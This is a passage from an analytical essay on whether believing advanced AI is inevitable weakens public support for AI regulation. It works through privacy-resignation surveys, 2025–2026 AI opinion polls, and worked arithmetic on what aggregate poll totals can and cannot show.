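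Even if people do warm to AI, they may not want fewer rules. None of these experiments tested whether a better opinion of AI lowers support for regulation. Drivers can be fond of their cars and still support compulsory brake inspections, and a patient who looks forward to medical AI may want regulators to test it because she plans to rely on it. A better opinion of AI seems more likely to weaken support for a pause, which would delay the benefits, than for safety testing.

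### Evidence from AI itself

No known experiment has varied how inevitable AI seemed and then measured whether people liked it more or wanted less regulation. *Understanding employee behavioral adaptation to AI-based job monitoring through system justification theory* (2026) applies a related theory to workers monitored by AI, but it covers how much effort they withhold, not their views on policy.

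The closest evidence on expectations comes from a German survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which gave 1,100 people statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, risk, usefulness and whether the development would be positive or negative. If people liked AI developments more because they expected them, the developments rated more likely should also have been rated more positively. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.05, which is not reliably different from zero and is far below the 0.54 in the 1975 study of future events. Criminal misuse of AI was rated the second most likely development and the most negative.

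This counts against any strong general tendency to like whatever AI seems likely to bring. The evidence is indirect, though, because the correlation compares different developments. People may rate criminal misuse as terrible, but slightly less terrible than they would if they thought it avoidable. Brauner and colleagues also compared respondents with one another. Those who expected more of the developments to happen saw slightly more risk and slightly more benefit in AI, but their overall opinion of it was no better or worse. Expectation may have no effect on opinion, or it may have two effects that cancel out.

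Trends over time don't support the theory either. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey study, reports that acceptance fell as AI was becoming part of everyday life.

### A law that seems inevitable

If people warm to a technology because they think it is inevitable, they should also warm to a law they think is inevitable. Two of Laurin's three field studies were about bans, and she concludes that polls taken before a measure starts will overestimate the opposition it meets afterward. If Congress passed strict AI rules, some opponents would presumably view them more favorably within days.

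Larger studies support this prediction. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, analyzed survey data from 49,674 people and ran six experiments with another 4,629. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands (Technical University of Munich, *Why people reject new rules*, 2025). In the experiments, half the participants read that a measure, such as a meat tax or a vaccine mandate, was about to start, and the other half read that it had been in place for a year. People resented the measures more when they were still to come.

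The researchers have a different explanation from Laurin's. They think people notice their own potential losses while a change is under way, and pay more attention to the benefits for society once it is over. In one experiment, describing those benefits in advance reduced resistance. If the researchers are right, a law can become more popular without anyone deceiving themselves. BPS Research Digest points out that the study did not account for general trust in government, which may matter a good deal for AI.

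Most AI laws would restrict companies rather than ordinary voters, so both the early resentment and the later warming should be weaker than with smoking bans. Heavy chatbot users might be an exception if a law made their favorite product worse.

The same psychology could lower support for a law before it passes. Democrats in Kay's study thought less of a Gore presidency when it seemed unlikely, and people who are sure that governments will never control AI could come to think less of regulation in the same way. They might decide that strict rules would have been clumsy or bad for medicine anyway. Their support for regulation would then fall without their liking AI any more than before, and a researcher who looked only for rising enthusiasm for AI would miss the change.

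## The view that resigned people still want rules

A retired teacher may be sure that companies will build superhuman AI, doubt that Congress can restrain them, and still tell a pollster that she strongly supports strict rules. Saying so takes little effort, and the rules might do some good. If most fatalists reason this way, fatalism has little effect on how much support people report, and feeling powerless may even make them want rules more.

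### When a doubtful measure is worth backing

Suppose that a person backs a measure when

expected reduction in harm × value of avoiding the harm > personal cost

The expected reduction is how far, in percentage points, a voter thinks the measure would lower the chance of harm. Suppose two voters, Ana and Ben, both value avoiding serious harm from AI at $50,000. Ana thinks a law on safety testing would lower the chance of that harm by 2 points, so the law is worth 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 to her. Ben expects companies to evade most of the law, so he puts the reduction at 0.1 points, which makes it worth $50 to him. If a pollster asks whether they support the law, both have a reason to say yes. If the law comes with a $200 tax, Ana still comes out $800 ahead, but Ben would lose $150 and rejects it.

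To support the law at a price of $200, a voter has to expect a reduction of more than 0.4 points, but any expected reduction is enough if the law costs nothing. If Ana slowly lost faith in the law, she would reject the tax once her estimate fell below 0.4, but she would still endorse the law at 0.1. So fatalism should reduce people's willingness to pay for the law before it reduces their endorsement of it.

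This is close to Rogers's multiplication, with the cost subtracted at the end. If Ben became much more worried and valued avoiding the harm at $500,000, his 0.1 points would be worth $500 and he would accept the tax. Witte would instead expect him to start avoiding the subject.

Few people make calculations like these, but the prediction depends only on their agreeing more readily when agreement requires little of them. Ben would still have a reason to oppose the law, even in a poll, if he thought it would delay a medicine he needs and the delay mattered more to him than $50.

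Everyone pays the tax if the law passes, so a voter can treat it as the law's price. Campaigning, by contrast, takes time beforehand, so a campaigner has to ask whether her own effort will change anything. If Ana would gain $1,000 from the law and thinks a weekend of canvassing would raise its chance of passing by one in a million, her expected benefit from canvassing is a tenth of a cent. Almost nobody would canvass out of self-interest alone, however hopeful they were, so people who do it presumably care about others. If Ana counts the same $1,000 benefit for each of 250 million other adults, her weekend is worth $250,000. Personal powerlessness, the belief that her canvassing changes nothing, would remove her reason to give up the weekend but leave her opinion of the tax the same.

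### Limiting the harm from AI that companies build anyway

On this view, people's support for a rule depends on how much they expect it to reduce harm, not on whether they expect advanced AI to arrive. Someone certain that it will arrive might put the chance of serious harm at 30 percent without testing rules and 28 percent with them. A skeptic who thinks the technology will probably stall might say 3 percent and 1 percent. Both expect the rules to lower the risk by 2 percentage points, so they have the same reason to want them. Believing that advanced AI is coming should therefore do little to weaken support for testing, incident reporting or limits on what AI systems may control.

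Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may think rules would do almost nothing to reduce the risk, but might still value a delay. A parent who thinks rules would postpone the disaster by five years could want them very much.

### Turning to the government

People who can protect themselves have less need of a law. Škrinjarić, Budak and Rajh reason that internet users often lack the knowledge and means to protect their data, so they might rely on laws instead. They also cite a 2007 study by Lwin, Wirtz and Williams, which found that people who think privacy rules are effective worry less. If that is right, people who doubt the rules will tend to worry more, and that worry could partly offset the discouraging effect of their doubt.

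Siebold and colleagues expect AI resignation to reduce demand for regulation, but they also describe a reaction that could have the opposite effect. They write that promises of order and restored control become attractive when people feel powerless, and they fear that authoritarian politicians will benefit. People drawn to such promises still want protection, though they may want something much cruder than a testing requirement.

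This argument works best for people who feel powerless only as individuals. People who also doubt the government have nobody obvious to turn to. But some of them may want more regulation because they think current rules are too weak, much as a resident who complains about ineffective police may want more officers.

### Support on principle

If Ben decided that the law would achieve nothing, its expected effects would give him no reason to support it, but he might support it anyway because he thinks it is right. Plenty of people would support a law against bribery in a country where the police take bribes. Similarly, someone may believe that companies have no right to risk other people's lives, and want the law to forbid it even if the companies ignore the law.

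Doubt that regulation will work doesn't weaken support based on moral principle. A strong sense of duty can also lead people to make sacrifices, as it does when they march for causes they expect to lose. Moral support should therefore hold up better than support based on expected benefits when acting on it takes money or effort. If researchers found that fatalists campaign for regulation as much as anyone else, principle would explain it better than a cost-benefit calculation.

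### Digital resignation

Data privacy offers a precedent, since most Americans dislike how companies collect their data and few think they can prevent it. Siebold and colleagues took the idea of digital resignation from work on data privacy, where it means wanting control of one's data but feeling unable to get it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) consider resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the feeling of helplessness. Resigned people differ from people who don't care, because by definition they want control.

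Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, measured resignation in a survey of 2,014 US adults, which Facebook funded with an unrestricted grant. In answer to two statements scattered among ten others, 91 percent agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 79 percent agreed that they had come to believe they had little control over it. The researchers counted the 74 percent who agreed with both as resigned. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* puts the share in 2015 at 58 percent.

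Most of the resigned respondents had not stopped paying attention. A longer report on the same survey, *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), reports resignation among 84 percent of people with more than a bachelor's degree and 70 percent of those with a high school education or less.

In the whole sample, 79 percent said it was urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information, including 53 percent who said it was very urgent. Since 74 percent were resigned to having lost control of their data, at least 53 percent of adults must have been both resigned and in favor of urgent regulation. That minimum is about 72 percent of the resigned group.

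Most resigned people also still objected to the practice. In the same survey, 88 percent of respondents rejected the idea that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about people without their knowledge. By the same arithmetic, at least 84 percent of the resigned must have rejected it. This fits the argument from principle better than the view that people come to like whatever they can't avoid.

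The Pew Research Center found a similar combination when it surveyed 5,101 US adults in May 2023. In *How Americans View Data Privacy*, McClain, Faverio and colleagues (2023) report that 73 percent felt they had little or no control over the data companies collect about them, and 61 percent were skeptical that anything they did to manage their privacy would make much difference. Yet 72 percent wanted more regulation of what companies can do with customers' information, and 7 percent wanted less.

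Pew also asked a question closer to doubt about control, and 71 percent of adults had little or no trust that the government would hold the leaders of social media companies accountable for misusing data. At least 43 percent of adults must have had this doubt and still wanted more regulation. That is about three in five of the doubters, so low expectations of enforcement did not stop most of them from wanting it, though they may have doubted the government's will more than its ability.

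Resignation and support for rules appear together in both parties. In a survey by the advocacy group Project Liberty (2024), 74 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats said they had little or no influence over social media companies' decisions, while nine in ten Americans supported a national privacy law.

### Whether resigned people want rules more or less than others

These totals show that people can be resigned and still want rules. Whether resigned people want rules more or less than everyone else is unclear, because neither Turow and colleagues nor McClain and colleagues report the two groups' support separately. In the Turow survey, the share of non-resigned people who thought regulation urgent could be anywhere from 19 to 100 percent.

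Even if Turow and colleagues had published the comparison, their definition of resignation would have biased it. Of the 26 percent of adults who weren't resigned, about a third didn't agree that they wanted control over their data. These people have little reason to want a privacy law, so including them would make the resigned look more supportive by contrast. A fairer comparison would set the resigned against only the 17 percent of adults who wanted control and did not think they had lost it.

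A student project by Detter (2022), *final project*, compares support more directly, using 1,993 responses to a June 2019 Pew survey that asked whether it was possible to go about daily life without companies collecting data about you. Of the 1,276 people who said it was impossible, 81 percent wanted more regulation, compared with 73 percent of the 717 who said it was possible.

Answers about control point the same way. Support for more regulation was 67 percent among people who felt they had some control over their data, 81 percent among those who felt they had very little and 79 percent among those who felt they had none. If resignation ended the wish for protection, support should have dropped sharply in the last group. (Of the people who felt they had a great deal of control, 75 percent wanted more regulation, but there were only 60 of them.)

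Detter predicted that resignation would not be associated with support for regulation, because resigned people would have no faith in the government's ability to regulate. But in a statistical model that controlled for party, ideology, age, education and attention to privacy news, people who thought data collection inescapable still had about 1.4 times the odds of wanting more regulation. Detter's commentary describes the effect as negative, but the model predicts who does *not* want more regulation, so a negative coefficient means greater support.

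The result is suggestive at best. Detter didn't weight the sample to match the population, and the model doesn't control for how worried people were. People who see no escape from data collection may also worry more about it, and that worry could be why they want a law. Resignation might even lower support among equally worried people, but the model could miss this effect if resigned people worry more. The survey question was also about escaping data collection in daily life, so it measures personal powerlessness more than doubt that a government could impose rules.

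### What resigned people do when protection has a price

The same surveys offer some evidence on the half of the prediction about cost. Turow and colleagues described a supermarket that offered discounts in exchange for personal information, and 47 percent of respondents said they would accept. Of those, 81 percent were resigned. These figures imply that about 51 percent of resigned people would take the deal, compared with about 34 percent of the others. Refusing meant giving up the discount, so resigned people were less willing to pay for their privacy, although most of them thought it urgent for Congress to protect it. Ben does the same when he endorses the law but rejects the tax. However, the supermarket was hypothetical, and turning down a discount is a private act that does nothing to get a law passed.

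*Privacy Cynicism and its Role in Privacy Decision-Making* reports that, in a survey of 993 Americans, people who were more frustrated, hopeless and disillusioned about protecting their privacy did less to protect it. But people can doubt that precautions help and still take them. McClain and colleagues found that the Americans who knew the most about privacy and cybersecurity were much more skeptical that their actions would matter than those who knew the least, but were also more likely to take precautions. Perhaps knowledge makes people doubtful while also showing them which settings to change.

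Most resigned people in these studies are also less fatalistic than the word suggests. Only 46 percent of Turow's respondents agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their data. According to Grant (2021), a study of 1,008 German internet users by Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini found that people did not consider privacy protection entirely futile. Many of the resigned are therefore like Ben, who expects a rule to do a little good, but the privacy surveys can't show how someone who is certain that AI will destroy humanity would respond.

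### Whether free endorsement can produce a law

Critics can object that support of this kind is too shallow to matter. The World Economic Forum's *83% of Americans want tougher regulations for data privacy* (2018) describes a HarrisX poll of more than 2,500 people, taken after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before Congress. In the poll, 83 percent thought regulation was needed, and 62 percent believed it would come within a few years. Five years later, the United States still had no comprehensive national privacy law. If fatalism stops people from writing letters, donating and voting, legislators may not respond to the support that remains in surveys.

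This endorsement might not last, either. *Why People Don't Demand Data Privacy*, an article by scholars in Techdirt, says that people are more likely to accept data collection and abuse when they are made to feel that these are inevitable. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025) likewise argue in *Data disaffection* that social structures cultivate this acceptance. Turow and colleagues share the worry and expect people a generation from now to take giving up their data for granted, because people tend to regard whatever is common as acceptable.

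Polls so far show little sign that resignation erodes support for rules. In 2019, Pew found that 81 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation of how companies use data. In 2023, the figures were 78 and 68 percent. Four years is too short to show what happens over a generation, but support has lasted through a good deal of disappointment.

The lack of a federal privacy law is also weak evidence that fatalism prevents legislation, because industry lobbying or quarrels within Congress could have blocked a law even if every voter had been hopeful. Turow and colleagues note that several states have passed privacy laws, and that California requires internet marketers to post a notice that lets people refuse the sale of their information. Legislators may need only a determined minority to push for a bill and enough general approval to make voting for it safe.

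People who endorse a law for free can supply the approval, and campaigners can also recruit them, since existing supporters provided most of the extra signatures in the British petition experiments. Fatalists may not be as easy to recruit. A campaigner would have to persuade Ben that the law would do more good than he thinks, or find him something to do that costs less than $50.

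## What AI polls show and what they cannot show

Polls on AI find a combination of views similar to that in the privacy surveys. Most people expect companies to build very advanced AI, and most want the government to restrain those companies. Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute is especially useful because the firm asked the same 2,000 US adults both kinds of question.

### Expectations and support in one survey

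The interviews took place online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and the margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, works for stricter control of advanced AI and presented the results as a mandate for oversight.

Respondents read a short description of each kind of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as treating patients or running a research project from start to finish. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents also read that proponents expected great benefits and critics warned of serious risks.

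The text that respondents read before the question was fairly even-handed about whether anyone should build superhuman AI, but less so about whether anyone will. It said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Respondents may therefore have been readier to expect superhuman AI than people who are asked the question without reading that text.

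Seventy-five percent of respondents expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, 15 percent expected something to prevent it and 10 percent weren't sure. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67, 23 and 11 percent. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

Respondents then rated several approaches to AI development on a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose." Seventy-three percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many supported regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Twelve percent opposed strong regulation. Sixty-four percent supported an "immediate pause" until someone proves the technology safe. On a separate question, 64 percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI before it is proven safe and controllable or that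 nobody should ever develop it, including 30 percent who chose "never."

People could support as many approaches as they liked. Since 73 and 64 add up to 137, at least 37 percent must have supported both heavily regulated development and a pause. They may want a pause now and slow development later. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52 percent supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have endorsed both, which is harder to reconcile. Some of the support in any such survey probably reflects only a willingness to agree with whatever the pollster proposes.

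### Concern and demand for rules in 2026

More recent polls find similar or higher levels of concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." The last question at least includes a drawback, but slower development is not much of a drawback to someone who already thinks the industry is moving too fast.

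Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. The share was 63 percent in February, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 65 percent around the start of June, in a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist. Labow reports 64 percent from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In these three polls, between 1 and 8 percent thought AI was advancing too slowly.

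Demand for regulation has also held steady. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65 percent said "too little." The center interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in June and July. Its second report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts the share at 68 percent, a rise small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose much more over those four months, from 49 to 61 percent. Worry about electricity bills may explain some of that. But a town can also refuse a data center, which makes it an easier target for people who doubt they can influence the AI industry as a whole.

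Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose among four paces of development, only 30 percent said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. This poll and the one that asked about an "immediate pause" were a year apart and worded differently, but many people who supported the pause would presumably have chosen a milder measure if offered one.

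### What the totals leave open

Large majorities expect superhuman AI, and large majorities want a pause. As with the privacy surveys, these totals don't show whether people who expect it are less likely to want a pause, so they can't rule out that expecting superhuman AI discourages people from wanting to stop it.

In Bryson Gillette's poll of adults, 67% expected superhuman AI, while the other 33% thought something would prevent it or weren't sure. Of the whole sample, 64% wanted a pause.

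Support for a pause among the 67 people who expect superhuman AI is lowest if all 33 of the others want one. The other 31 of the 64 supporters must then expect superhuman AI, so support in that group is 31 ÷ 67, or 46 percent.

Support for a pause among people who expect superhuman AI is highest if all 64 supporters are in that group. It is then 64 ÷ 67, or 96 percent, and nobody outside the group wants a pause.

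Everything in between is possible too. If *a* is the share of pause supporters among those who expect superhuman AI, and *b* is the share among everyone else, the totals require only that

67*a* + 33*b* = 64

The table shows five ways to satisfy this equation.

| Pause supporters among the 67 who expect superhuman AI | Pause supporters among the other 33 | Support among those who expect it | Support among the others |
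|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 33 | 46% | 100% |
| 37 | 27 | 55% | 82% |
| 43 | 21 | 64% | 64% |
| 49 | 15 | 73% | 45% |
| 64 | 0 | 96% | 0% |

The first and last rows are logical limits, and real opinion is rarely so lopsided. The second and fourth rows are both believable, and they have opposite implications even though their two poll totals are the same. In the second, people who expect superhuman AI are 27 points less likely to want a pause, as they would be if inevitability made a pause seem futile. In the fourth, they are 28 points more likely to want one, perhaps because they take the danger more seriously.

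The totals are more informative about heavy regulation, because more people support it. Even if all 33 people outside the group of 67 who expect superhuman AI support heavy regulation, the other 40 of its 73 supporters must be in that group, so at least 60 percent of the group supports it. By the same calculation, at least 64 percent of people who expect expert-level AI support it. Most people who expect advanced AI therefore favor heavy regulation, although that expectation could still reduce support considerably.

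The totals guarantee much less support for a pause. At least 52 percent of those who expect expert-level AI must support one, though sampling error could put the true minimum below half. Among those who expect superhuman AI, the minimum is 46 percent, as shown in the table.

About half the respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. They are closer to fatalism, since they don't expect to get the rules they may want. If they are exactly half, at least 46 percent of them must still want heavy regulation, and all of them might.

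In March 2026, 66 percent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76 percent agreed that people need to keep up with it, according to Ipsos' *Americans think they need to keep up with AI*. By the same arithmetic, at least 42 percent must have agreed with both, which is more than half of those who said people need to keep up. A person can consistently hold both views, although Ipsos calls them "incongruous." For example, a translator may take a course in AI tools because her clients now demand it and still wish the companies would slow down.

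Bryson Gillette asked every respondent whether they expected advanced AI and whether they supported AI rules, so it could settle the question for its own sample with one more table. The firm compared respondents by party, sex, age, income, education and knowledge of AI, but not by whether they expected advanced AI. No pollster seems to have published a comparison of support for AI rules between people who think advanced AI is inevitable and people who don't.

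### Better-informed respondents

The survey's nearest substitute is a comparison of people by how much they know about AI. Bryson Gillette asked adults what AI can already do, from recommending movies to deceiving people, and scored their answers out of 16. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15 percent got seven or fewer.

High scorers were more likely than low scorers to expect expert-level AI (86 against 59 percent) and superhuman AI (77 against 54 percent). They were also more likely to say that nobody should develop expert-level AI at all, or at least not until someone confirms that it can be controlled and made safe (71 against 45 percent). More of them considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79 against 48 percent). The researchers also report that support for stronger regulation rose with knowledge.

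The group that most expects advanced AI also most wants to restrain it. This seems to count against the idea that believing AI is inevitable weakens support for regulation, but a pattern across groups may not hold for the individuals in them. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming that it does the *ecological fallacy*.

The next table shows how the mistake could happen here, using 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers. The numbers who expect expert-level AI and the totals who object to developing it under current conditions come from the survey. The split of the objectors is invented.

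| | 100 high scorers | 100 low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Expect expert-level AI | 86 | 59 |
| Objectors among them (invented) | 58 (67%) | 20 (34%) |
| Don't expect it or aren't sure | 14 | 41 |
| Objectors among them (invented) | 13 (93%) | 25 (61%) |
| **All objectors** | **71** | **45** |

High scorers expect AI more and object to it more than low scorers do. But within each group, people who expect AI object less than people who don't, by about 26 points. That could happen if learning about AI made people more certain it was coming and more worried about it, while the certainty made them less likely to object. A researcher who saw only the group totals would then wrongly conclude that certainty makes people object more.

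The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to knowledge of AI. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, and 53 percent had been to college, compared with 22 percent of low scorers. Some low scorers may also have hurried through the questionnaire. People who click at random get low scores, and their answers on every other topic drift toward the middle. Low scorers were less impressed than high scorers by all of the risks of AI and nearly all of its benefits. For example, 68 percent of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 91 percent of high scorers. Careless answering would produce this pattern, but people who know little about a subject may also just have weaker opinions.

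For a pause, the pattern across groups seems to reverse. A pause was among the three most popular approaches for women, people without a college education, people with household incomes under $50,000, people who said they knew nothing about AI, and low scorers. All of these groups were less likely than average to expect expert-level AI, although women were only one point below. A pause was not in the top three for high scorers. One could argue from this that people who expect AI do lose interest in stopping it.

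That argument would rest on the same fallacy. It is also weak because Bryson Gillette published only the rankings for these groups. If high scorers support every kind of regulation more than low scorers do, they could support a pause more and still rank it fourth.

### Comparisons between individuals

A few researchers have compared the policy views of people with different beliefs about AI, though none of those beliefs is quite fatalism. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its report on the first round of interviews, groups people by the effect they expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 43 percent among those who expected a very positive effect, 47 percent among those who expected a somewhat positive one, 57 percent among those who expected equal good and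 bad, 79 percent among those who expected a somewhat negative effect, and 83 percent among those who expected a very negative one.

Pessimists therefore want more regulation than optimists do, with no sign of the reversal that Witte's critical point would suggest. If the most pessimistic people had given up on protection, their support for regulation should have been lower than that of the mildly pessimistic. It was four points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Support does level off among the most pessimistic, either because it is already too high to rise much further or because a few of them have given up.

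Twelve percent of the most pessimistic respondents said the government had done too much, twice the share among somewhat negative respondents. That is only about 35 people out of 292, and their answers don't show why they think so. Some may think regulation protects big AI companies from competitors, or distrust anything the government does.

The Annenberg question measures pessimism rather than fatalism because it doesn't mention whether anyone could change the outcome. A person may expect very negative effects because she thinks the government has done too little, in which case her view of regulation explains her pessimism and not the reverse. Party could also account for part of the pattern, as Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans and much more likely to want regulation. The poll would not count anyone in denial, in Witte's sense, as a pessimist.

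The questions in a German survey came closer to the issue of control. In June 2023, the polling institute forsa telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over for the federal government's press office. It asked whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable, whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether the European Union's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links each answer to the few others that best predict it. Their figures are the model's estimates, which may differ slightly from a simple count.

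Among people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48 percent thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. This fear predicted opinions of the rules' strictness far better than age, education or politics did. But 77 percent of respondents had never heard of the rules, so their answers probably expressed a general feeling that somebody should be tougher on AI.

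The same fear hardly affected whether people wanted legal requirements at all. About 90 percent did, and fear of losing control accounted for 0.4 percent of the variation in their answers. Combining the model's published probabilities gives support of roughly 91 percent among the most fearful and 88 percent among the least. When nine in ten people say yes to a yes-or-no question, almost nothing can make much difference to the answer. Researchers could better detect the effect of fatalism by asking how strict the rules should be, or what people would give up for them.

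The German results don't fit the resignation view very well, since the people most afraid of losing control of AI were the most likely to want stricter rules. However, people can fear that AI will become uncontrollable without being convinced that it will, and those who are convinced may see no point in stricter rules.

One prediction from Cremaschi and colleagues' model does fit the resignation view. For a hypothetical person over 60 who had no interest in AI, had never searched for information about it and had seen nothing about it in the media, the model predicted strong fear of losing control but below-average support for legal requirements. Someone who avoided the subject to control their fear would fit this profile, but so would someone who had never cared about technology and was mildly suspicious of it. Even among people who had seen nothing about AI in the media, 82 percent supported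 legal requirements, compared with 92 percent of those who had seen something.

### Expecting AI and expecting catastrophe

Few polls ask about inevitability directly, and commentators sometimes infer a belief in it from answers to other questions. Bevan (2026) wrote in *To AI or Not To AI?* that Americans see the expansion of AI "as all but inevitable," citing an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent expected to use AI tools more in the future. But people can expect to use AI more without believing that its expansion is inevitable.

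Even people who genuinely believe that superhuman AI is coming may not think that disaster is unstoppable. YouGov asked Americans about AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that nobody would survive if any company or government built a superintelligence. 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. If opinion had changed little since Bryson Gillette's survey eight months earlier, and if people understood "superintelligence" and "superhuman AI" to mean the same thing, at most a third of those who expect superhuman AI think it would kill everybody (22 ÷ 67).

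Agreeing with Yudkowsky doesn't make someone a fatalist either. He claims that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it. He offers this as a reason to prevent superintelligence, which would be pointless if nobody could prevent it. To expect catastrophe, a person must also believe that somebody will build it. The two polls are consistent with anywhere from zero to 22 percent of Americans holding both beliefs.

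Comments on a poll can be as hard to interpret as its totals. In the Live Science poll, 76 percent of voters wanted to stop or delay AI, but most commenters thought it was too late even for a delay. The commenters may have voted for a halt they considered impossible, or they may have been a small, unusually pessimistic group who voted differently from most voters.

The Associated Press interviewed some of the people in the AP-NORC poll for a story that Fortune ran as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). One of them, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, adding that AI was "going to evolve." He feels powerless and expects AI to keep developing, but he also said he didn't know where it would end up, so he wasn't predicting a catastrophe.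 These views are consistent with wanting a law to keep a human driver in every truck, and also with thinking such a law would be a waste of time.

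## Whether fatalism matters among equally worried people

Someone who thinks nobody can stop AI is probably more worried about it than someone who thinks Congress could stop it next year, and worried people tend to want more regulation. So if fatalists support AI rules as much as everyone else, fatalism may make no difference, or it may lower support while their extra worry raises it by about as much. To tell which, researchers have to compare fatalists with people who are just as worried but less fatalistic.

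### How worry can hide the effect of fatalism

Researchers usually make this comparison with regression, which estimates how support changes with fatalism while worry stays the same. They often give the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. A standardized coefficient of −0.2 for fatalism means that, among equally worried people, those who are one standard deviation more fatalistic support regulation 0.2 standard deviations less on average. If support is measured on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a difference of 0.3 points.

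Suppose that, apart from influences unrelated to worry or fatalism,

support = 0.5 × worry − 0.2 × fatalism

and that worry and fatalism have a correlation of 0.5. A person who is one standard deviation above average in fatalism will then be, on average, half a standard deviation above average in worry. Her fatalism lowers her support by 0.2, but her extra worry raises it by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The raw correlation between fatalism and support is therefore

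−0.2 + (0.5 × 0.5) = +0.05

Fatalism lowers support for AI regulation at every level of worry, but a pollster who compared fatalists with other people without accounting for worry would find slightly more support among the fatalists.

The size of the distortion depends on how strongly fatalism and worry are correlated. In every row of this table, the effect of fatalism among equally worried people is −0.2.

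| Correlation between fatalism and worry | Raw correlation between fatalism and support |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.20 |
| −0.5 | −0.45 |

Fatalism and worry could also be negatively correlated, since someone who thinks AI is unstoppable and wonderful is fatalistic but not worried. If most fatalists were like that, the raw correlation would make fatalism seem to lower support for regulation more than twice as much as it does.

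Regression removes the distortion only if the survey measures worry well. If scores on the worry questions had a correlation of 0.8 with people's actual worry, the estimated effect of fatalism in the first row would be about −0.09 instead of −0.2. A single question about "concern" could easily have a lower correlation.

### When fatalism causes the worry

Holding worry constant can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a man who has never thought much about AI reads that no government could control it, and the article frightens him. His worry is a result of his fatalism. With the same numbers as before, the article lowers his support by 0.2 because rules seem futile and raises it by 0.25 because he is afraid, for an overall effect of +0.05. A regression that held worry constant would capture only the −0.2.

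Witte's model implies the opposite error. If fatalists control their fear by denying the danger, fatalism lowers the worry they report. If it lowers worry by 0.3, support falls by another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The full effect would then be −0.35, but the regression estimate would again be only −0.2.

A survey taken at one time can't show whether worry led to fatalism, fatalism led to worry or something else caused both, since each could produce the same correlations. An experiment can better distinguish these explanations because the researchers decide who reads a frightening article. A survey can still show whether fatalists want regulation less than other people who are equally worried.

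### Confidence that governments can control AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* comes closest to making this comparison for AI, using a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. To measure worry, the survey asked respondents to rate four statements from 1 to 7, one that AI is likely to cause human extinction and three that it may harm them, people in the United States and future generations. The outcomes are support for slowing AI down and support for banning the most advanced kinds, scored separately.

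The survey measured something close to confidence that AI can be controlled, though it had no scale for fatalism. Respondents said how much they trusted governments as a part of AI systems, whether governments had the power to enforce AI regulations effectively, and whether they had the power to regulate AI development at all. The researchers averaged the answers into an index of trust in government. The average answer was 3.1 out of 7 on the first question and 4.8 on the second. Americans evidently didn't trust governments much with AI, but they were more inclined to think governments could enforce rules on it.

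The table shows how this index was related to support. The second row is calculated from the published correlations, and the other figures are the researchers' own.

| Trust in government and support for... | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Holding perceived risk constant | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Holding trust in AI companies, trust in AI and personal characteristics constant | +0.23 | +0.20 |
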